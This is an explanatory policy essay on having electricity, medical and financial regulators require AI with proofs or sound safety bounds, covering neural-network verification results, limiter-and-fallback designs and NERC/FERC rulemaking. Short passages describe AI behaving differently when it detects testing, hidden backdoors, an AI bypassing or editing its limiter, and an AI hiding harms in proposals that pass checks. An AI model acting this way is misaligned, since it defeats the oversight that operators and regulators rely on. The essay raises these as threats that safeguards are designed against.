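# Requiring verified AI through the regulators of electricity, medicine and finance

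## What the proposal is and which regulators could carry it out

Verified AI is an AI system, or a larger system containing one, that comes with a checkable proof or a sound numerical bound showing that it meets a stated safety specification under stated assumptions. Some AI safety researchers want such evidence for AI in high-stakes uses such as power grids, medical devices and automated trading. Governments could create a new authority to require it or leave the task to the bodies that already supervise those industries. In the United States, these are the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for electricity, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for financial markets.

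Electricity is the clearest case. Grid operators redispatch power plants all day, ordering some to raise output and others to cut it so that supply matches demand and no line is overloaded. Suppose a company wants an AI system to issue those orders itself. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues for trying this. The blackout of April 2025 in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours and led to at least eight deaths, and an AI system might detect signs of an overload within milliseconds. It might also save money, since operators who cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout keep spare plants running. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing.

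So far grid operators mostly use AI for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for control-room staff at the Texas grid operator. At the California grid operator, AI agents go through more than 500 requests for next-day outages in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decision, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive of the firm that built the software. An AI that gave the orders itself would act without that review. Researchers on the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which concerns AI coordination of small devices at the edge of the grid, say system operators are reluctant to adopt such coordination because it lacks safety guarantees.

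Before allowing the redispatch system, a regulator would want an exact list of what the system must never do, such as let voltage fall below a set level or leave less than a set number of minutes of backup power. It would also want to see the description of the grid that the company's engineers relied on, and to have reason to believe that the system's orders stay within the limits in every situation the description allows, including those nobody thought to try. Dalrymple's example is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts renewable output. Finally, the regulator would ask what takes over when the real grid no longer resembles the description.

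### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave demands of this kind a general form with three parts. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. It should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The *world model* describes the AI's surroundings mathematically, so that one can work out the consequences of a given output. It must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and it should err towards caution where it simplifies. The *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, and it must provide a quantitative guarantee.

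The strongest guarantee is a proof that no input leads to a violation. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker but still useful. If the verifier reports a bound of one in a million, the true probability, within the model, is no higher. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates that converge on the right answer as computing time grows. The term "verified AI" excludes these estimates. This narrower meaning is sensible for regulators, because an agency that must approve a system by a certain date can do little with an estimate that may still be wrong by then.

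The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability that the system will meet its specification in reality as at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An AI that issues orders every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If its grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the formula gives a probability of at least about 0.90 for the whole year, even with a flawless proof. According to Dalrymple, nuclear safety standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. To match that, the grid model's chance of error per step would have to be about one in a billion.

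A model can be highly reliable if it is deliberately vague. Engineers can let the model allow any demand within a wide band, rather than forecast demand exactly, and require the verifier to show that the orders are safe throughout the band. The drawback is that a system that must be safe across the whole band will be more cautious and hold more in reserve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar treatment for human behaviour, which nobody can predict well. They also want monitors that compare the live surroundings with the model, and a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state when the two diverge.

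One practical advantage for a regulator is that its staff need not understand the neural network. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so the agency can concentrate on challenging the specification and the world model. The grid suits this approach because engineers have good equations for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also list a medical diagnosis agent among their examples. Its world model would have to describe human physiology and disease as well as the patient's environment, and its specification includes precise diagnosis and effective treatment. Nobody today can write these down nearly as precisely as a power-flow calculation.

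### Testing, certification and "trustworthy AI"

Testing runs a system on a sample of situations and counts the failures. It finds real faults but can miss serious ones. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Testing is also impractical for confirming very low failure rates. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from conventional safety engineering, put the usual target for critical computer systems at less than one failure per billion demands, meaning occasions on which the system has to act. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence by tests alone takes about three billion trials without a failure, or more than 28,000 years for an AI that acts every five minutes. A simulator can run the trials much faster, but the result then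 depends on how well the simulator matches the grid, so the regulator again has to judge a world model.

Certification is a decision by an authority, or by a body it recognises, that a product meets a standard. The decision may rest on test reports, an audit of the maker's procedures or a proof, so a certified system is not always a verified one. A proof has no legal effect until an authority accepts it. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that a regulator that did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the version of the system in use.

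"Trustworthy AI" is a looser term. Bloomfield and Rushby use "trustworthiness" for attempts to gain confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. They lean towards the "dependability" perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

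Yet the simple guards they recommend can themselves be verified. A grid company could place a limiter between the AI and the power plants. This simple, separate component would check each proposed order and block or replace any that breaks a fixed limit. If the company proved that no forbidden order gets past the limiter, the combined system would count as verified AI, even though nobody had proved anything about the neural network. This works best where ordinary instruments, such as voltage meters, can measure what the guard has to check. A guard for a self-driving car may need AI just to detect other cars.

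### The argument for equal strictness

Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass exceptionally rigorous safety certification. They argue that AI systems at least as safety-critical may plausibly arrive soon, and that these should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer should have to show that the system is safe, with evidence good enough to justify high confidence. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

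The parity argument is persuasive about how much confidence a regulator should require, since it would be odd to hold a pump controller to a stricter standard because it contains no neural network. But it doesn't establish what kind of evidence the regulator should require. Aircraft and medical devices are approved on a mixture of tests, analysis and controlled engineering processes, and few come with a proof of the whole system. To justify requiring proof, one must also accept that tests cannot provide enough confidence in a system whose inner workings nobody understands. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that engineers should build guards around the system. A regulator persuaded by both the case for proof and the case for guards would set the required level of confidence and let the company choose between a proof about the AI and a proof about its guard.

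Binding rules in single industries are more interesting now than in 2024, because hopes of reaching the same end by general agreement have faded. In 2024, a programme led by Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had advanced faster than expected and that the programme was dropping its plan to fund specialised AI of its own. By May 2026 Ammann, the new director, judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity but still lists energy dispatch and medical-device controllers as possible applications.

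### Why existing regulators attract the proposal

Sector regulators already have legal powers, inspectors who know the industry, and penalties that firms take seriously, all of which a new AI agency would have to acquire. The firms these regulators supervise also cannot easily leave their jurisdiction. A utility cannot move its transmission lines abroad, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs the FDA's approval to sell it in the United States, and a broker needs registration to deal with the American public. An AI developer may ignore a voluntary standard, but will find it harder to ignore customers who cannot lawfully use its product without a proof. This pressure is indirect, and it weakens if the developer earns so little from the sector that it would rather lose the customers than supply a proof.

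Current American policy also favors using existing regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards, and to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. However, the framework does not suggest that those regulators should demand proof, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it is not binding and directs no agency to act.

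Critics of this route think AI needs its own agency. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argues for an agency focused on AI and free from older habits of detailed control, and warns against adding AI to existing regulators' authority. This objection is strong for a model that serves every industry at once, but weaker for a redispatch system, because the hard questions there are about voltage, reserves and failing transformers, which people who know the grid must answer.

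### Three kinds of rule

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) distinguishes rules by what they specify. A prescriptive rule specifies a design or an action. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the statistical properties of the data used to train certain systems, as Coglianese and Crum discuss elsewhere. A performance standard specifies an outcome. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a car's braking system, which should pass the same test whether or not it contains AI. A management-based rule specifies a process. For example, a regulator might order each utility to write, follow and keep revising a plan for finding and controlling the risks of its AI.

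A prescriptive rule can require proof only by naming a method, so it becomes outdated when the method does. A management-based rule can require a firm to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe for a stated use. But unless the rule also specifies the evidence, the firm chooses it and may well choose tests. A performance standard can make proof necessary without naming it. The regulator sets a limit and a maximum probability of breaking it, and requires the company to show beforehand that the system complies. Test records are enough if the permitted probability is fairly high, but if it is very small, the company can hardly show this without a proof or a sound bound, because testing would take too long, as in the 28,000-year example.

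The duty to show compliance beforehand matters as much as the limit. A bare order to avoid blackouts would leave the regulator with nothing to enforce until one occurred. NERC's *Results Based Standards* warns that requirements set at too high a level create accountability only when harm occurs. A preventive version could follow the formula for risk-based requirements in NERC's *Results-Based Reliability Standard Development Guidance*, which is to state who, under what conditions, shall do what, to achieve which result that reduces a stated risk. For redispatch, such a requirement might oblige every company that lets software issue orders without human confirmation to hold independently checkable evidence that the chance of a voltage violation is below a stated figure, and to renew that evidence after each change to the software.

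Coglianese and Crum doubt that performance standards can do much to regulate AI. Such standards require a known problem and a way to measure it, and regulators have neither for general-purpose models. These models, which include large language models, can do many tasks, including some their developers did not foresee. In Coglianese and Crum's example, a restaurant uses one to take orders, which seems harmless, and then to answer questions about life-threatening allergens. They prefer management-based rules for such models, but allow that a performance standard may work when a model is confined to a single, well-defined function. Redispatch is such a function, so a regulator can avoid much of their objection by writing its rule for that use rather than for the underlying model.

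In electricity, NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the generation needed to run it. FERC approves these standards and can enforce them in the United States. They do not cover local distribution. In medicine, the FDA oversees medical devices, including software. It decides whether a product is a device largely by its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. In finance, the SEC supervises securities markets, and the CFTC supervises markets for futures and most swaps. In the European Union, national authorities supervise trading firms under common rules, and the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates them.

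Any of these bodies might weaken the requirement by granting waivers, no-action letters or other exemptions that let firms avoid meeting a rule in full. Firms will press hardest for exemptions when an unverified system performs better than any verified one, and the White House has already asked Congress for regulatory sandboxes, which typically let firms try out products under relaxed rules. These bodies might also move too slowly. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may need a new proof, but regulators usually take much longer than that to change a rule.

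## What can be proved about an AI system today

A regulator can usefully demand only evidence that companies can produce. Engineers can now prove exact statements about fairly small neural networks and about the ordinary software around an AI system. They can prove almost nothing about how a large language model will behave, although they can sometimes prove that a limiter will stop its most dangerous actions.

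### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such trials support a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

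If an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times per million miles on average. Even a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example but read too much into the record when they conclude that the vehicle probably fails less than once in a million miles.

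The formula also assumes that the trials match the conditions in which people will later use the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The earlier miles would then be poor evidence. Ordinary testing also cannot detect some failures. An attacker can build a backdoor into a network so that it misbehaves only on a secret trigger, and can make the backdoor cryptographically hard to find. A sufficiently capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

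Engineers can reduce the number of trials by combining parts and testing each one separately. If two detectors each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, then both miss it at most once in a million. A few thousand trials of each would give roughly the same assurance as three million trials of the pair. But independence is a strong assumption, since a camera and a laser scanner may both fail in the same fog.

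### How a verifier handles a neural network

A neural network is a long formula, so one can reason about all its inputs at once instead of sampling them. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Let the safety specification be y ≤ 1.2.

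Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, carries the range of each quantity through the formula. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The difference x₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method treats the two terms as if they could reach their maximums at the same time. The first term reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is 1.

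Splitting the inputs at x₂ = 0.5 and bounding each half separately solves this. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, neither term can exceed 0.5, so y ≤ 1. The two halves cover every possible input, which proves y ≤ 1 and therefore y ≤ 1.2.

If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have refuted it with the counterexample x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 1. On larger networks, the verifier may also run out of time without proving or refuting the specification.

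Better tools need fewer splits because they track how each quantity depends on the inputs. When both terms of the example are positive, x₂ cancels out and y equals x₁ − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Linear bound propagation uses such cancellations. The leading tools combine it with splitting and run both on graphics processors.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check one by one. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero, so a network with k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ᵏ cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only 300 neurons each, but 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical verifier must find bounds tight enough to settle vast numbers of cases at once.

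### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives the paper's results for α,β-CROWN on five groups of problems.

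| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

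Verification tools have improved a lot on the older problems. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the 138-million-parameter image classifier but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the classifier's properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, are harder because they multiply quantities and pass them through more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformers in these problems had already been cut to two or three layers, and problems that a simple method could solve had been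 removed.

The properties are also modest. For most of the image networks, the property to be proved is that a small change to a picture cannot alter the network's answer, and that answer may still be wrong. These proofs take a lot of computation even for networks that researchers have trained specifically to make proofs easier. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

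Verifiers make mistakes too. The judges penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which still finished fourth, and one from the winner. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The judges had no counterexample to show that any of these proofs was false, but the people who proposed the problems warn that this group may fail to expose false proofs, and the judges penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems. A regulator should hesitate to accept such a result unless a separate program can check the proof. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a longer-term goal of the competition, so for now a company would often have only the tool's answer to submit.

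Another weakness is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the result of almost every operation. A property proved with only a tiny margin may therefore fail when the system runs. A regulator could require a safety margin well above the rounding error, or a verification tool that accounts for rounding.

AI has also begun to help build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck finished second, and the judges penalised none of its answers.

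Large language models remain far outside this range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes bounds on the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. The bounds cover only changes to the numbers representing the input words that are much too small to turn one word into another. They also depend on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were false. Raising it to 2 removed the false ones but lowered the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The GPT-2 check used only 50 distinct samples, so the 3/n rule can only bound the rate of false certificates at about 6%. These tests support the bounding method but don't prove its bounds, even for one predicted word.

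### Demonstrations in electricity, medicine and finance

The most developed demonstrations concern optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest way to run power plants without breaking the grid's limits. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver, but its answer may overload a line. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first provable worst-case guarantees for such networks. It expresses the search for the worst input as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU in the network has a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. A solver then finds the largest violation of a limit over the whole range of inputs. The same approach bounds how far the predicted settings can be from the best ones, and how much more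 they can cost.

Venzke and colleagues applied the method to grids of up to 300 buses, the points at which lines, plants and consumers connect. The guaranteed worst-case violation was up to ten times as large as the worst that conventional methods had found. This gives a regulator a strong reason to distrust a test log, although a conservative engineer might have allowed for some of the difference. The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of training inputs, and the researchers could reduce the violations by training the network on a wider range than it would receive in use.

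Exact methods of this kind are too slow for large networks and for the full alternating-current equations, which include voltage and are nonlinear. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) therefore uses faster bounds of the α,β-CROWN type during training to reduce the network's worst-case violation. If the resulting bound lies within the operating limits, the settings are safe throughout the input range. If not, the company still has an upper bound on the size of any violation. A regulator might accept that for a minor limit, but probably not for one whose violation could start a blackout.

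The power-flow problems in the 2026 competition cover four such limits: the balance of power at each bus, the load on each line, the output of each generator, and voltage. Settling 68 of the 69 problems is impressive, but each covers only small changes around one pattern of demand for which engineers already know a workable solution. Each also tests whether violations stay within a chosen tolerance, which is a weaker requirement than having no violations. A utility would have to cover every pattern of demand in its operating range, including when lines are out of service.

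Scale is less of an obstacle for simpler calculations. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies neural-network verification tools to a simplified grid model with 8,316 buses that allows for the failure of individual components. It bounds the optimisation problem itself and proves nothing about an AI, but it suggests that the bounding methods can work on models as large as a real transmission grid.

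Each action a controller takes changes the situation in which it acts next, so a proof about one output is not enough. Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the system settles. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 problems about the stability of a small flying robot under a neural controller, proving 68 and refuting 12. These problems used a small neural network to approximate the physics of the robot's motion, so the proofs apply to a real robot only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Another set of control problems involved systems with two to six state variables, whereas a power grid has thousands.

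The method in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) provides weaker evidence as grids grow. It uses formal proof for small systems and samples for medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for proof rises steeply with size. If enough of the proofs and sample checks succeed, the paper describes the guarantee for medium-sized systems as "almost assured". That may be a reasonable engineering judgement, but it isn't a proof, so a rule that demands verified AI would have to exclude it.

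In medicine, *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) examined networks that predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. Automated insulin pumps can use such predictions to choose a dose. The researchers checked whether more insulin always led to a lower predicted glucose level, as physiology requires. Networks trained in the usual way predicted accurately but broke this rule, and a pump that relied on a faulty prediction could give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low. A different training method produced networks that obeyed the rule with little loss of accuracy. Obeying the rule does not by itself make a dose safe, so regulators would still need evidence about the whole pump.

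The sentence filters in the competition are closer to medical chatbots. They are two small networks that sort sentences into categories, one trained on medical questions and the other on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The property to be proved is that rewording a sentence does not change its category. α,β-CROWN refuted this for 662 of 1,080 groups of rewordings. A successful proof covers only the small filter, not the larger model that turns sentences into numbers or any advice the chatbot goes on to give.

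The best-known financial work concerns conventional software. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) applied a proof system called Imandra to the matching logic of exchanges and dark pools, which are private venues that do not display orders before they trade. They consider, for example, whether the rule for ranking orders is consistent. If order A has priority over B, and B over C, then A should have priority over C. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on the sequence in which the venue compares them. Matching logic suits proof because it consists of exact written rules. A trading model that has learned from past prices has no such rules to examine, and nobody has an exact description of how the market will respond to it.

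### Proving a limiter instead

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the AI unverified and proving something about a limiter that checks the AI's proposals. For example, a transmission line might be allowed to carry at most 100 megawatts. Every five minutes the AI proposes new orders for the power plants, and the limiter calculates how much power those orders would send down the line. The limiter has to leave room for changes in demand or wind, which could add up to 8 megawatts in five minutes.

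If the next proposal is dangerous, the limiter blocks it and hands control to a fallback, here a simple conventional program. Suppose the fallback needs five minutes to take effect, after which it lowers the flow faster than any unexpected change can raise it. The flow could grow by 8 megawatts during the current interval and by another 8 before the fallback takes effect. The limiter must therefore block any proposal that would put more than 84 megawatts on the line. A proposal of 90 megawatts would not break the limit immediately, but the flow could exceed it before the fallback took effect.

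With this rule the flow never exceeds 100 megawatts, whatever the AI proposes, provided it starts at a safe level. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, calls a similar design a "black-box simplex architecture". The limiter only has to check that the fallback can still recover, which may require looking just two steps ahead. The company can also replace the AI without repeating the proof, as long as the limiter, the fallback and the grid stay the same. The drawback is that the AI is not allowed to plan to use 16 megawatts of the capacity.

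The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If a heatwave raised the flow by 20 megawatts in five minutes, a margin of 16 megawatts would be too small. The margin would also be too small if a faulty meter showed too low a flow, so the model has to allow for measurement errors. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of guards, with the simplest and best understood at the bottom.

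The fallback must also be safe for as long as it may have to run. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failed train that comes to a halt as an example of a safe failure. A grid cannot safely stop in the same way, because shutting down every plant would cause a blackout. Stopping an insulin pump is safe for a while when the patient's glucose is low, but dangerous if the pump stays off for many hours.

Finally, the AI must have no way around the limiter. An AI with an operator's password might send orders to a plant directly, and one that can edit the limiter's settings might raise the limit. The company has to prevent both with separate hardware, restricted permissions and ordinary security work. An inspector should check these as closely as the proof. Financial rules already require pre-trade controls, which are a kind of limiter.

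Even a perfect limiter prevents only what its specification rules out. A cap on an insulin dose is easy to state, but no similar number separates good medical advice from bad. Advice to wait until Monday may be right for one patient and fatal for another. An AI can also do harm within the limits. It might keep every line below 100 megawatts while always cutting off power to the same district, or place hundreds of small trades that together move a price. A regulator can add limits on totals and patterns, but only for the problems it anticipates.

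Separate limiters can also interact badly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many serious failures, including the banking collapse of 2008, arise from unexpected interactions among components that each work as intended. If the limiters at fifty trading firms all withdrew orders in the same second, the market could lose most of its buyers even though each limiter met its specification. A proof about one firm's system would not reveal this, so the regulator would need a model of the whole market.

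A highly capable AI might hide harmful effects in proposals that pass every check. As a defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything harmful. This would be hard to apply to redispatch, where many sets of orders are usually acceptable. A weaker version limits the AI's freedom to choose among them.

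### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* presents the main case against relying on proof. Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, so it can at best concern a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For example, engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would run without certain internal faults. They had no proof that the spacecraft would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state of a complicated system, such as a human body, to prove what will happen to it.

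*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model need not be precise. It can be a sound overapproximation, which is a model broad enough to include everything that can happen, like the wide band of demand described earlier. Such a model can be true even if nobody knows the full starting state. The line in the limiter example works the same way, because the limiter requires only the largest possible rise in flow, not its actual course.

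The reply is convincing where engineers can defend such a bound but weaker elsewhere, as its example from biology shows. The essay proposes showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This would be much simpler, and would err on the side of caution by also ruling out some useful gene therapies. But according to the essay, the wider screening system it proposes is too hard to build with current capabilities. Overapproximation removes the need for complete knowledge, but people still have to know enough to be sure that the bound holds.

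Dickson also objects that guarantees will last only for short periods. This matters little for a system with a limiter, because the check has to cover only the time the fallback needs to take over. The objection is more serious for actions that no fallback can undo, such as giving a drug.

Dickson and Ammann both doubt whether a valid proof describes the machine actually in use, and this objection is harder to dismiss. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to one system, and tamper-resistant hardware. Signatures can show that a file has not changed, but a regulator that accepted proofs would still need to send inspectors to check physical facts, such as whether a meter is connected to the right line.

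The two sides disagree less about where to apply the method than their argument suggests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for fields with solid scientific knowledge and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not recommend the method for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. Dickson expects verification to keep improving the software of vehicles and infrastructure. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far the method can spread beyond such fields, and whether AI will help it do so in time.

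### The falling price of software proofs

The standard example of verified software is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes other researchers' use of language models on seL4 itself.

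The new proofs are not quite comparable to seL4's, since they cover selected properties and some have limits on input size. Even so, work that only a few specialist teams could afford is becoming routine. This is especially useful for limiters, which are ordinary programs. A medium-sized utility that could never have paid for years of expert proof might soon be able to verify its limiter's code, and a regulator would have less reason to exempt the utility on grounds of cost.

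ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the attempt to build verified "gatekeepers" described above, now concentrates on making this kind of work faster. According to Ammann, it moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for proof and mathematical modelling. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. One of its aims is a shared database in which many AI agents can develop a model and its proofs at the same time. The database would accept a theorem only after checking its proof, so a mistaken agent could add a false result only if the checker or the underlying assumptions were wrong.

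Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to prove by conventional means that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. The programme is therefore interested in neural certificates, in which one network learns a Lyapunov function for a system that another network controls. The difficult search happens during training, and a small, trusted program checks the result. The competition problems about the flying robot are an early example. The programme hopes to extend such methods to uses like balancing the energy grid, which it estimates could bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

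Making proofs easier to produce does not answer Dickson's central objection. Dickson expected AI to become good at proving theorems, but argued that describing the world and deciding what counts as safe are harder. Ammann partly agrees: as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help them do so, for instance by producing surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

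None of this work verifies the behaviour of a large language model. Anthropic's proofs are about code, but a language model's answers are determined mostly by billions of numbers set during training. Even if a company proved that its software never crashes, never leaks memory and multiplies those numbers correctly, the model could still recommend a fatal dose of a drug.

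## How grid reliability standards could require it

NERC and FERC already have the legal power to require verified AI in control rooms. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows them to set and enforce requirements for the reliable operation of the bulk power system, which includes the control systems that the transmission network needs. Reliable operation means keeping the system within its thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a sudden disturbance or unexpected component failure does not cause cascading failures. A rule about software that controls power flows easily fits these definitions. The electricity industry would also have to vote for the rule, and winning that vote would be harder than establishing legal authority.

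### How a standard becomes binding

NERC drafts each standard, usually through a team of industry experts, publishes it for comment and puts it to an industry ballot. NERC then files the standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC cannot rewrite the text, so if it disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.

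In March 2026 FERC approved a cybersecurity standard for lower-risk grid systems as NERC had proposed it. Two members of the public had objected that the standard required companies to detect intruders without adequately specifying how to respond to them (Federal Register, 2026). FERC replied that NERC had reasonably chosen to consider responses separately. FERC might also approve a weak AI standard as proposed and leave its gaps to be considered separately.

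FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. It did so in July 2026 in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026), after NERC had documented several disturbances in which data centres and similar customers caused or contributed to instability on the grid. FERC left the drafting to NERC but gave it until the end of the year to file standards addressing the problem. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These standards treat AI facilities as large consumers of electricity and do not cover AI that runs the grid, but FERC could use the same kind of order to require standards for such AI.

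The ballot is a serious obstacle. A standard needs two-thirds of a weighted vote, and at least 75% of the ballot pool must return a ballot. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), each segment of the industry, such as transmission owners or generators, has equal weight. In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 people vote for a standard and 116 against, so 75% are in favour, but the average of the eight voting segments is only 68.6%. The segment for regional grid operators has ten voters, of whom eight vote yes. If two of the eight changed their minds, the average would drop to 66.1% and the standard would fail. Regional grid operators are also the companies most likely to want an AI redispatch system.

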